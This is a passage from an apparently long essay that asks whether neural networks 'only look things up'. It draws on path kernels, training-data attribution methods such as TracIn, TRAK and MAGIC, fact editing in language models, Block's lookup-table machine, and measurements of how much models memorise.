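This no longer holds in a deep network, because the query's gradient changes during training. Suppose training raises w from 1 to 2 in the network f(x) = w²x. The output rises from x to 4x, an increase of 3x. The gradient on the query is 2wx, so it changes from 2x to 4x. Multiplying the change in w, which is 1, by the initial gradient gives 2x, and multiplying it by the final gradient gives 4x. To get the correct 3x, we have to add up the contributions along the whole path. The final parameters do contain a sum of the examples' gradients, as Domingos claims, but matching a query against that sum does not in general produce the network's output.

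### What efficiency leaves open

Whether a kernel is efficient depends on the class of functions it has to cover, and someone has to choose that class. The function x₁x₂x₃ is one of the 161,700 three-input parities of 100 inputs. It is also one of the ten three-input parities of the first five inputs, and a kernel with ten features, and hence ten stored examples, can represent all ten. Aaronson raises the same difficulty about what people know. Whether 432,150 is composite looks hard as a question about large numbers in general but is easy as a question about numbers that end in 0. A defender who picks the class after seeing the network can make its kernel look efficient, so the timing test applies to the class as well as to the kernel.

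Much of complexity theory also concerns how the need for computing resources grows as inputs get longer, but a trained network is a single function of fixed size. Aaronson notes that playing perfect chess on the usual board takes perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, which counts as a constant because the board never grows. He replies that growth rates are usually a good guide to the resources needed in practice. This problem affects Hsu's bound less because the bound gives specific numbers for specific sizes.

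Even a redescription that takes little computation may not describe the method a system uses. If someone adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same total, 5,050, with far less work, but it does not describe what that person did. Likewise, if a small Gaussian machine matched a network perfectly, we would learn that the network's function is simple by the standard of the Gaussian kernel, but not how the network computes it. Šekrst and Skansi make a similar point about minds. They think efficiency is necessary for solving some problems but not sufficient for consciousness, since an ordinary computer easily multiplies ten-digit numbers.

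A description can be true even if it is long or takes a lot of computation. A list of the position and speed of every molecule in a glass of water would be true, though useless for predicting when the water will boil. Likewise, the sum over examples and steps behind the path kernel is not false just because it takes 5 × 10¹⁴ operations. Those operations are wasted if we only want the network's answer, but they would show how much each of the 50,000 examples contributed to that answer during training, which we cannot find out by running the network.

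## Whether the stored examples make a difference to the output

The sum behind the path kernel assigns each training example a share of the network's output. A defender can argue that these shares matter if they reflect causal influence. On this view, a network stores an example in an interesting sense only if changing or removing the example would change the output in the way the description implies. This resembles the counterfactual conditions on implementation, except that the training data changes rather than the input.

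The made-to-order kernel K(x, x') = f(x)f(x') fails this test. Suppose f is a network trained on 50,000 images, and we store the first image, x_0, with the weight 1/f(x_0). Deleting x_0 from the kernel machine makes the output zero for every query. But if we delete the same image from the training set and retrain, the new network will probably behave much like the old one. The formula would also work just as well if we stored the second image instead, or a photograph from outside the training set.

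The path kernel should do better, because its stored examples are the real training data. Both *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* and Guo and colleagues describe prediction as using what the network has stored from those examples. If we read this description causally, removing an example should remove that example's contribution to the output.

### Two examples that disagree

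Take the network f(x) = wx, starting at w = 0, with two training examples. Both have the input 1, but one has the label 1 and the other has the label 0. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, gradient flow gives

dw/dt = (1 − w) + (0 − w) = 1 − 2w

The first bracket is the contribution from the example labelled 1, and the second is the contribution from the example labelled 0. The solution is w = ½(1 − e^(−2t)), which rises towards ½, midway between the two labels.

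The tangent kernel between the query x = 1 and either example is always 1, so each example's share of the output is its own push added up over training. After time T, the shares are

- T/2 + ¼(1 − e^(−2T)) for the example labelled 1
- −T/2 + ¼(1 − e^(−2T)) for the example labelled 0

The sum of the two examples' shares tends to ½, but each share grows in magnitude without limit. At T = 3 the shares are about 1.75 and −1.25, and at T = 10 they are about 5.25 and −4.75. The network hardly changes between these times because the two examples push it in opposite directions almost equally. The shares keep growing because each is the total of one example's pushes, including those that the other example cancels.

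Deleting the second example's share from the formula at T = 10 leaves an output of 5.25, whereas training without that example gives an output of about 1. Deleting the first example's share leaves −4.75, whereas training without it leaves the output at 0.

The path kernel theorem holds for all of these runs. In the run without the second example, the first example's share is 1, which is the whole output. Its share was 5.25 in the run with both examples only because the second example kept pulling w away from the first example's label, so the first example's error never disappeared. The path kernel between the query and the first example is 10 in both runs, but the example's weight falls from 0.525 to 0.1. The theorem gives the shares for any run we have carried out, but we can't use it to work out the shares in one run from those in another.

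The linear-layer memory that Irie and colleagues describe has the same limitation. Deleting every entry that came from the second example would leave w at 5.25, a value that gradient flow on these data never reaches.

Ordinary kernel machines also need refitting when an example is removed, because the weights on the remaining examples usually change. So it would be unfair to reject the path kernel just because deleting one term gives the wrong answer. But refitting an ordinary kernel machine is a well-understood calculation that leaves the kernel unchanged, whereas a new training run can change both the weights and the path kernel.

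When training takes finite steps, even a single run doesn't fix the shares uniquely, because they depend on the choice of route that Bell and colleagues pointed out. Consider the model

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₁w₂x₃

with both parameters at 1. Suppose that in one step, example A, with the input (1, 0, 0), raises w₁ to 2, and example B, with the input (0, 1, 0), raises w₂ to 2. The output on the query (0, 0, 1) rises from 1 to 4. If we follow the straight line between the settings, A and B each get a share of 1.5. If we move w₁ first, A gets 1 and B gets 2, and moving w₂ first reverses these numbers. Without A the output would have reached only 2, and the same is true without B, so each example made a difference of 2.

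### What survives of a push

In the two-example run, later training shrinks any change made to w at time t to a fraction e^(−2(T − t)) of its size by time T. If we count only the part of each example's changes that remains at time T, the example labelled 1 contributes ¼ and the example labelled 0 contributes −¼. These are also the values of the *influence function*, which measures how fast the output would change if we slightly increased an example's weight in the loss.

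*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for training in finite steps. It estimates the effect of leaving an example out of one update. The formula starts with the example's gradient at that update and multiplies it by I − η_t H_t for each later step t, where η_t is the learning rate and H_t is the table of second derivatives of the loss. It then takes the inner product with the test point's gradient and multiplies by the learning rate of the original update. In the two-example run, H_t is 2, and the product of the factors 1 − 2η approaches the exponential above as the steps shrink.

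| At T = 10 | Labelled 1 | Labelled 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the output along the path | 5.25 | −4.75 | 0.5 |
| Part that survives to the end | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Output minus the output after retraining without the example | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The effects of removing individual examples add up to 0, but the output is 0.5, so those effects can't also be a breakdown of the output, which is what the path kernel provides.

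The surviving effects are only half the true effects here because removing one example out of two is a large change. With fifty examples labelled 1 and fifty labelled 0, removing one of the zeros raises the output from 0.5 to 0.50505, and the influence function predicts 0.505. That example's path share at T = 10 is about −5. Removing all fifty zeros raises the output to 1, but the sum of their influences predicts only 0.75.

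### Predicting the result of retraining

Researchers in *training-data attribution* look for formulas that trace a network's outputs to its training examples. The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining, which *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) defines as removing an example, retraining with the same settings and the same random starting parameters, and comparing the losses on a test example. Doing this for every example usually takes far too much computation. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes a less demanding experiment, which involves training 512 models on random halves of the data and comparing those trained with a given example to those trained without it.

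TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, is the attribution method closest to the path kernel. Each time training uses an example, TracIn multiplies the learning rate by the inner product of the example's and the test point's loss gradients, and adds the result to the example's score. In an idealised version with one example per step and exact loss changes, the scores add up to the total fall in the test point's loss.

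Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn on CIFAR-10 after giving wrong labels to 10 per cent of the training images. They ranked each image by its influence on its own loss, and the first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels. Two other methods, one based on influence functions, found less than half. The ranking is useful for cleaning data, but the experiment did not test whether TracIn's scores predict the effect of removing an example.

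Another objection is that removing an example can be the wrong way to test whether it matters. If a dataset contains two copies of an example, deleting only one may change nothing, even though the copies together have a large effect. This is a good objection to removing examples one at a time, but an experimenter can avoid the problem by removing groups.

In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) test groups of examples by training networks on random subsets of the data. They predict each network's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset, then compare the ranking of the predictions with the ranking of the real outputs. The correlation between the two rankings, called the *linear datamodeling score*, is 1 if they agree perfectly and about 0 if the predictions are no better than chance. The main experiments use 100 subsets, each containing half the data, and average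 the outputs of five networks per subset.

Their own method, TRAK, treats the trained network as a kernel machine and calculates what refitting would do. It replaces the network with a linear model whose features are the network's parameter gradients at the end of training, compressed by a random projection. Before some averaging and clean-up, the score of example i for a query x is

φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(x_i) · (1 − p_i)

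Here φ(x) is the compressed gradient, Φ contains the compressed gradients of all the training examples, and p_i is the probability the network gives to the example's correct label. The part before the dot is a kernel in the strict sense. The inverse in the middle reduces the similarity in directions that many training examples share, so copies of the same example split the credit. For the two-example network with squared error, φ is 1, ΦᵀΦ is 2 and the errors are ±½, so the same calculation gives ±¼, which are the surviving effects in the table.

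TRAK predicted the outputs of image and text classifiers about as well as *datamodels* did, with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that datamodels are linear regressions fitted to the outputs of many retrained networks. Park and colleagues found that TracIn and influence functions predicted much less accurately. A kernel machine built from the tangent kernel can therefore capture some of how networks depend on their data. This is better evidence for the kernel description than matching outputs, because a kernel constructed to match the outputs would have failed this test.

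TRAK predicts how networks behave on average over the random choices in training, whereas *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) estimates what one particular network would have done with different data. It fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples, then calculates the influence function exactly by differentiating the final loss backwards through every step of training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) repeated such tests over several training runs and retrained 300 networks for each fraction of data removed.

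| Test | Data removed at random | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods, CIFAR-10 classifier (Ilyas and Engstrom) | 1% | 0.25 |
| MAGIC, same classifier (Ilyas and Engstrom) | 1% | 0.96 |
| MAGIC, fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B (Ilyas and Engstrom) | 1% | 0.97 |
| MAGIC, CIFAR-10 classifier, average of ten runs (Chen and colleagues) | 1% | 0.91 |
| The same | 5% | 0.78 |
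| MAGIC, fine-tuning a small language model on stories, average of four runs (Chen and colleagues) | 1% or 5% | above 0.99 |

The earlier methods in the first row include TRAK, which was designed for a different question, so the comparison is somewhat harsh. The random projection may also hurt its performance. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves that too much compression can make an influential training example look no more influential than an unrelated one.

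These results show that a particular network's output can depend predictably on its training examples, at least for small random removals. They support the kernel description less directly. Chen and colleagues write each influence as an inner product of two vectors. The first is the gradient of the test measurement with respect to the final parameters. The second is the response of the final parameters to a change in the training example's weight, including the effects of later steps on that change. Because the two vectors are computed by different rules, the score is not symmetric and therefore not a kernel, even though it resembles a comparison between a query and a stored example.

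MAGIC also requires a lot of computation, three to five times as much for each test prediction as for training the network. Chen and colleagues tried to cover 500 predictions with only 50 of its backward calculations. With 1 per cent of the data removed, their best method reached a correlation of 0.34 on images and 0.39 on stories.

### Long runs and related examples

Predictions are much less reliable when training takes large steps. Deng and colleagues compared predicted influences with the real effect of leaving one example out of one update. For a small image network trained on MNIST, the correlation was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 but only 0.09 at 0.001. Their formula treats the effect of each step as linear, which introduces errors that grow with step size and accumulate over training.

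The formula also has to match the optimiser. In one experiment, the language model GPT-2 was trained further with AdamW, a variant of Adam. A formula that assumed plain gradient descent reached correlations of 0.37 to 0.48, and one that followed AdamW's actual updates reached 0.73 to 0.84.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied MAGIC to language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In a model with 86 million parameters, the calculated effects grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step. At 0.45 per cent, they would grow by a factor of about 10⁵⁹ over the full run of 30,518 steps. The numbers became too large for the computer in 44.7 per cent of the blocks of text scored. When the researchers limited this growth, the calculated effects had a correlation of only 0.17 with the retraining results in one run and 0.22 in another. With 12 subsets per run, they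 could not distinguish either correlation from chance. In the two-example network, by contrast, later training damps every push.

MAGIC worked well again over shorter stretches of training. Lee and colleagues used it to score the effects of 100 training steps at four stages in a model with 152 million parameters, and the scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the results of retraining. On the same tests, the inner product of loss gradients at a single checkpoint, which is the tangent kernel multiplied by the two loss slopes, had a correlation near zero. So knowing which inputs a network treats as alike at one moment may not help much in identifying the training examples its output depends on.

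The influence of a particular block of text depended on the run. Changing the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser produced a new ranking of the same blocks, which had a correlation between −0.01 and 0.09 with the old one. The broad types of text that mattered stayed much the same. Removing all the worked arithmetic examples from a further stretch of training left the model unable to solve any of 200 test problems. When the same number of random blocks was removed instead, it solved 148. The worked examples had the same format as the test problems, so some of this difference may come from the model learning the format. If these results are typical, a network's abilities depend heavily on the kinds of examples in its training data, but which individual examples matter depends partly on the run.

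The effect of removing several related examples together is hard to predict, even when the influence of each one is estimated accurately. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, considers an artist who wants to know whether a model would still have produced an image without any of the artist's work in its training data. Most methods would add up the separate influences of the works. Gunn argues that this can fail badly for closely related examples, as it did for the fifty zeros. The remedy is to include higher-order terms, which measure how removing one example changes the effect of removing another. For the fifty zeros, successive terms bring the prediction from 0.75 to 0.875, then 0.9375, and on towards 1. Gunn proves that a method of this kind can make the error as small as we like if these terms shrink fast enough, and a few experiments with a tiny language model support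 that assumption.

### What activates individual keys

The key-value reading of feed-forward layers needs a different test, because its keys and values are parameters rather than training examples. A key should respond to a recognisable pattern, and changing the value paired with it should change what the model does when that pattern occurs.

Geva and colleagues tested the first half of this claim. They sampled 160 keys, ten from each layer, and collected the 25 passages of training text that activated each key most strongly. Annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the passages often ended in the same word, while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic. Removing the last word of a passage usually changed the key's activation more than removing the first.

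The evidence about values was weaker. In up to about 3.5 per cent of cases in the upper layers, a value's top-ranked next word matched the word that followed the passage activating its key most strongly. This is far above chance, but most values had no such match. In at least 68 per cent of the cases examined, the layer's top-ranked word differed from that of every individual value, so the layer's output was usually a blend of values.

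Geva and colleagues did not repeat the annotation on an untrained network. This control matters because an untrained key also has 25 strongest passages, and those might well end in the same word, since similar inputs tend to produce similar activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the worry is serious. Heap, Lawson and colleagues used a popular method for extracting interpretable features from language models, and features from transformers with random parameters scored about as well as features from trained ones on an automated measure of interpretability. They did not study individual keys, but their result shows that finding a pattern is not enough to establish that training stored something.

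### Editing facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested the second half of the claim by intervening inside a language model. They gave it prompts about facts, such as the location of the Space Needle. They added noise to the representation of the subject's name, so that the model no longer gave the correct answer, and then restored its internal activity one place at a time. Restoring the activity of feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last part of the name, recovered much of the correct answer's probability. They then changed the weights of one such layer so that the model gave a new answer of their choice.

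The successful edit seems to show that the layer had stored the fact. But we can write a new association into any matrix. To make W return the value v for the key k, replace it with

W + (v − Wk)kᵀ/(kᵀk)

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) returns (2, 0) for the key (1, 0). Changing the rows to (5, 1) and (5, 3) makes it return (5, 5) for that key and leaves the output for the perpendicular key (0, 1) unchanged. The same kind of edit works equally well on a matrix of random numbers. Meng and colleagues use a more careful version that limits the damage to other associations, but their edits, like this one, show only that a layer can control the output, which may be true even if the original fact was stored elsewhere.

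Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found this kind of mismatch in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* For each layer, they compared how much restoring it helped the model recover a fact with how well they could edit the fact there. The two were almost unrelated, and edits often worked in layers where restoration had little effect. Success in editing is therefore poor evidence about where a fact was stored. The experiment does not show that either result is wrong, because restoration and editing are both real interventions.

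Switching off existing units avoids this problem because it adds nothing new to the network. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) identified a handful of feed-forward units in the language model BERT for each of many facts. Setting these units to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activity raised it by about 31 per cent. Changing a comparison set of units had much less effect. This is good evidence that particular units contribute to particular answers.

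It is less clear whether those units store facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, used similar methods to find units for grammatical patterns, such as the choice between "this" and "these". Changing the units shifted the probabilities, but often not enough to change which word was more likely. The same kind of unit may therefore support both facts and grammar, so calling it a stored fact would describe only some of its uses.

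If a model consulted one stored record whenever a fact was relevant, changing that record should change its answers to all questions that depend on the fact. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. After an edit, the models often gave the new answer to the original question without adjusting their answers to related ones. This makes it unlikely that editing one layer usually changes a single record on which all the related answers depend. Feed-forward layers could still act as memory, because the models may store many of the related facts separately.

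## Whether a kernel description shows that a network only looks things up

Suppose a kernel description of a network passes all the earlier tests. An engineer could have written down the kernel before training, a modest number of training examples reproduce the outputs, and removing an example changes the network as the description predicts. This would not show that the network only memorises its data and retrieves it, because retrieval covers a wide range of processes. Philosophers have studied the extreme case, a machine that does nothing but retrieve.

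### Block's machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that someone could type within an hour and in which at least one side makes sense. The list is finite because a person can type only finitely many strings of letters in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

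When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Another version stores a tree with one reply to each remark the judge could make at each point.

The machine responds sensibly whatever the judge types, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

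According to Block, the machine lacks "richness" of information processing. He suggests that richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he can't say much more about it. He adds in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, because its processing would still be of the most elementary sort. So his objection doesn't depend on the machine echoing its programmers, although he does compare it to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other.

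The note matters for language models because people wrote most of their training text. By Block's standard, one has to know what happens between the input and the output to tell whether a model is like his machine, not just that the text came from people.

### Why some critics care about its size

Block estimates that an hour-long test would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives a figure of 10⁴⁰⁰ entries for conversations of 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000. Block says his counterexample only has to be logically possible, because his target is a claim about the concept of intelligence.

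The computer scientist Stuart Shieber thinks physical possibility matters too. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he calculates the longest Turing test a memorizing machine could pass, given how much information space can hold and how fast signals travel. He puts the limit at a few seconds in his summary, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015). If he is right, anything that keeps up a long conversation in our universe must be doing something other than looking up replies.

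Aaronson makes a related point in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. Because the table is finite, computability theory gives no reason to think that computers can't pass the test. The difficulty is the table's size, which grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence might be the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block answers that this concedes his main point, because it puts a condition on internal processing. He also thinks the condition is hard to state correctly, since a variant of his machine might meet it if a system only has to postpone the explosion until the test is over, while people might not meet it if a system has to avoid the explosion altogether. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's argument because it locates the machine's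 fault in its linguistic behaviour instead of its internal processes.

A trained network is far smaller than Block's machine, and its size does not grow with the number of training examples. If it retrieves anything, it retrieves it from a much more compact store.

### From a weighted sum to a lookup table

The argument that networks only look things up relies on an analogy between kernel machines and lookup tables. Both store examples and compare each query with them, so a kernel machine seems to be a lookup table that allows approximate matches. The analogy is weak because a kernel can carry out a much more demanding comparison than Block's machine does. Block's machine only checks whether two strings match letter for letter, and everything else is stored on its tape.

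There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 written sums of two two-digit numbers, such as 17 + 25, so an ordinary lookup table needs 8,100 entries. Suppose a kernel gives two sums a similarity of 1 if they have the same total and 0 otherwise. This is a valid kernel because φ(x) can be a list with one position for each possible total from 20 to 198, containing a 1 at the total of x and 0 everywhere else. A machine with this kernel needs only 179 stored examples, one for each total, weighted by that total. The query 17 + 25 has a similarity of 1 to the stored example 20 + 22, so the machine returns 42.

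This machine has to add 17 and 25 to find the right entry in its list of memorised sums, so calling it a lookup table leaves out the addition, which now takes place inside the kernel. Replacing the stored 20 + 22 with 11 + 31 would not change any answer, but replacing the kernel with exact matching would leave the machine without an answer to 7,921 of the 8,100 sums.

Block's machine could change in the same way. Suppose its kernel treated two conversations as alike whenever they called for the same reply. The tape could then be much shorter, but recognising that two conversations call for the same reply takes much of the skill the original tape was meant to replace. Block judged his machine by its elementary processing, so his verdict doesn't apply to the modified machine.

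The phrase "simply memorizes the data" in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* leaves out whatever the kernel contributes. The lookup comparison is still fair for some kernels, such as the exact-match kernel for XOR or a very narrow Gaussian. We have to examine a network's kernel to decide whether it resembles these.

### What a fixed kernel would still rule out

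A defender of the kernel description can accept all this and ask where the kernel came from. If an engineer supplied it before training, the network has learned only the weights on its stored examples.

Using the same-total kernel would seriously restrict what a machine can learn. It could learn whether a total is even, prime or greater than 100, but never whether the first number is larger than the second, because it always gives 17 + 25 and 25 + 17 the same answer. Of the 2⁸¹⁰⁰ ways to label the 8,100 sums yes or no, it can represent only 2¹⁷⁹. The benefit is that it can learn any of these 2¹⁷⁹ labellings completely from one example of each total.

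This version of the defender's claim is substantial, and it fits Domingos's view that gradient descent only selects among predefined features. But it concerns the limits of learning, and a network with those limits could still do a great deal of processing on each query. The claim also seems false of most practical networks, whose tangent kernels change considerably during training. When training changes the kernel, the network learns part of the comparison as well as the weights.

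### An objection that cuts both ways

Suppose a person would give exactly the same replies for an hour as the version of Block's machine that stores a tree. If we encode the replies as numbers, the person and the machine compute the same function, so any kernel machine that reproduces one also reproduces the other. Block thinks the person is intelligent and the machine is not. Whether or not he is right, having an equivalent kernel machine can't be a reason for treating them differently.

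Networks with the same outputs can have different path kernels. But having a path kernel does not show whether a network only looks things up, because a network that has merely fitted random labels also has one.

If a description fits every function, it can't count as evidence for or against a network's abilities. This is a problem for enthusiasts as well as sceptics. Layers of random numbers and tables of coin tosses can also be described as key-value memories or kernel machines, so such a description doesn't show that a layer contains knowledge or that a network has grasped which inputs are alike.

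The word "representation" has a similar problem. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, observes that machine-learning researchers use it so liberally that the claim that networks have representations becomes trivial. Yetman proposes a stricter test, under which an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables behaviour that holds up under small changes in circumstances, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A street map of Toronto meets these conditions for someone who navigates by it, but not for someone who can only use it to soak up spilled milk. We cannot tell from a kernel formula alone whether a network has such states.

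### "Mere implementation"

Sceptics about neural networks have also drawn conclusions from what networks could compute in principle. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could at best implement classical symbolic systems, which manipulate structured symbols according to rules. If so, psychologists could ignore the networks, as a programmer can ignore a computer's wiring.

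McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, think this objection is partly right. Networks with several layers can approximate any function, including those that symbolic systems compute. A network's success might therefore come from implementing the structures psychologists already believed in, so it doesn't show that those structures are obsolete.

Neural networks can approximate any function, but this shows only that a network could implement a symbolic system, not that networks are merely symbolic systems. The corresponding argument about kernels concludes that networks are merely kernel machines because kernel machines can approximate any network. If both arguments worked, the same network would be merely a symbolic system and also merely a system that compares inputs with stored examples.

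McGrath and Russin's main criticism is that "not all implementation is 'mere'". Someone who already knows the rules of chess learns nothing about them from the shapes of the pieces, but someone trying to work out the rules by watching games could learn a lot, because eight pieces of the same shape probably move in the same way. Researchers who study the mind are like the person watching. McGrath and Russin accuse Fodor and Pylyshyn of switching between a loose sense of "implementation", in which the theory being implemented can leave many details open, and a strict sense, in which it specifies every step in advance. The conclusion that networks have nothing to teach us requires the strict sense, but networks are easy to classify as implementations only in the loose sense.

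It is easy to show that a network equals a kernel machine with some kernel or other. To conclude from this that the network only looks things up, and that nothing interesting happens inside it, we would already have to know the kernel, and it would have to be simple.

### Measuring memorisation in bits

Researchers can measure how much a network has memorised without writing it as a kernel machine. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) use compression to do this in *How much do language models memorize?*. The higher the probability a model gives to a passage, the fewer bits it takes to encode it using the model. They compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of such text. If a passage takes 40 bits with the reference model and 25 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 15 bits of it. If it takes 45 bits with the trained model, the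 memorised amount is zero. They need this comparison because a model may solve an arithmetic problem by calculation, even if the problem was in its training data.

To measure how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens chosen from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 704 bits. As they added sequences, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

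On web text, memorisation first increased with the size of the dataset, then fell as the models began to generalise. One explanation is that a model without room to store every passage has to share information between passages. Models trained on large datasets could still complete some training passages word for word, but they completed unseen passages at almost exactly the same rate, so memorisation was not needed to explain these completions. Morris and colleagues had carefully removed duplicates, and models trained on repeated text may memorise more.

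A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, could memorise about 29 billion bits if the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter holds at that size. This is about 0.002 bits per token. The model could therefore store many complete passages, but far from most of the text.

Networks sometimes generalise for reasons other than lacking the capacity to memorise their training data. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Some models generalised immediately even though they had more than enough capacity to memorise the training problems.

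Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and generalising. They measured how long each model took to solve unseen division problems, and how long it took to memorise random labels containing as much information as the training set. According to their fitted curve, random labels that filled a tenth of a model's capacity took about 37 passes through the data to memorise, and labels that filled half of it took about 3,100. A given dataset fills more of a smaller model's capacity, so smaller models memorise it more slowly. They generalised first, while larger models memorised first and generalised later, a delay known as *grokking*. The model size at which the two times were equal correlated with the size at which grokking became consistent, though with a systematic offset.

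Estimates of capacity differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises two earlier results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, while Song and Ye found about 0.785 for their models. Estimates also depend on the amount of training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier group measured 2 bits per parameter when models saw each fact 1,000 times, but 1 bit when they saw it 100 times.

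Basareh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on sets of 45 to 49,920 random facts, for up to 40,000 passes. The width needed to memorise every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. However, they count the table of vectors for entities and relations separately, and that table also grows with the dataset, so the result does not mean that a model of fixed total size can hold exponentially more facts. When the facts had some structure, such as a relation that always holds in both directions, the models used it to memorise more, whereas a table with a separate entry for each fact would gain nothing from it.

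### Lookup tables in the philosophy of language models

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, propose treating Block's machine as a null hypothesis: researchers would assume that a language model only retrieves stored answers, then look for evidence against this. They take the hypothesis seriously because networks can memorise the answers to millions of randomly labelled items, and because a model's training data may include the questions researchers use to test it. They conclude that language models are more than lookup machines because, although they can repeat long stretches of text, they can also blend patterns flexibly into new text.

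Yetman reaches a similar conclusion about the well-known description of language models as systems that haphazardly stitch together sequences of words from their training data. This description may only describe the task of predicting text from statistics and leave open how a model does it. If it means that models draw their outputs from a lookup table, we can test that claim by giving models cases that the table would not contain.

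In one such test, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, leaving out a quarter of the possible game tree. On ordinary games, 99.98 per cent of its moves were legal, almost the same as for a model trained without the gap. In another, researchers gave a language model 60 examples pairing numerical colour codes with names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The correct name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. This rose to 36 per cent when they rotated the whole colour space, which made every pairing new but kept the relations between colours the same, and fell to 13 per cent when they shuffled the pairings randomly.

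The Othello result is strong evidence against a table that requires exact matches. The colour result is also evidence against one, although the model was usually wrong. Neither result rules out comparison with stored examples under a richer kernel, since the machine with the same-total kernel also answered thousands of sums it had not stored.

Some researchers therefore compare language models to tables with *approximate retrieval*, which group inputs that share features. Yetman gives the example of a translator that stores English words by their pairs of adjacent letters. "Kitty" is not in its table, but it shares the pairs "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so the translator returns *chaton*, French for "kitten". Yetman replies that the groups are plausibly learned representations of the inputs, so approximate retrieval is one way for representations to work, not an alternative to them.

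The number of shared letter pairs is a simple kernel, and not a very good one for translation. "Kitchen" also shares three pairs with "kitten" ("ki", "it" and "en"), so the translator would call a kitchen a *chaton* too. One could correct this by adding "kitchen" to the table or by using a kernel based on more than spelling, but only the better kernel could also help with other words that aren't in the table.
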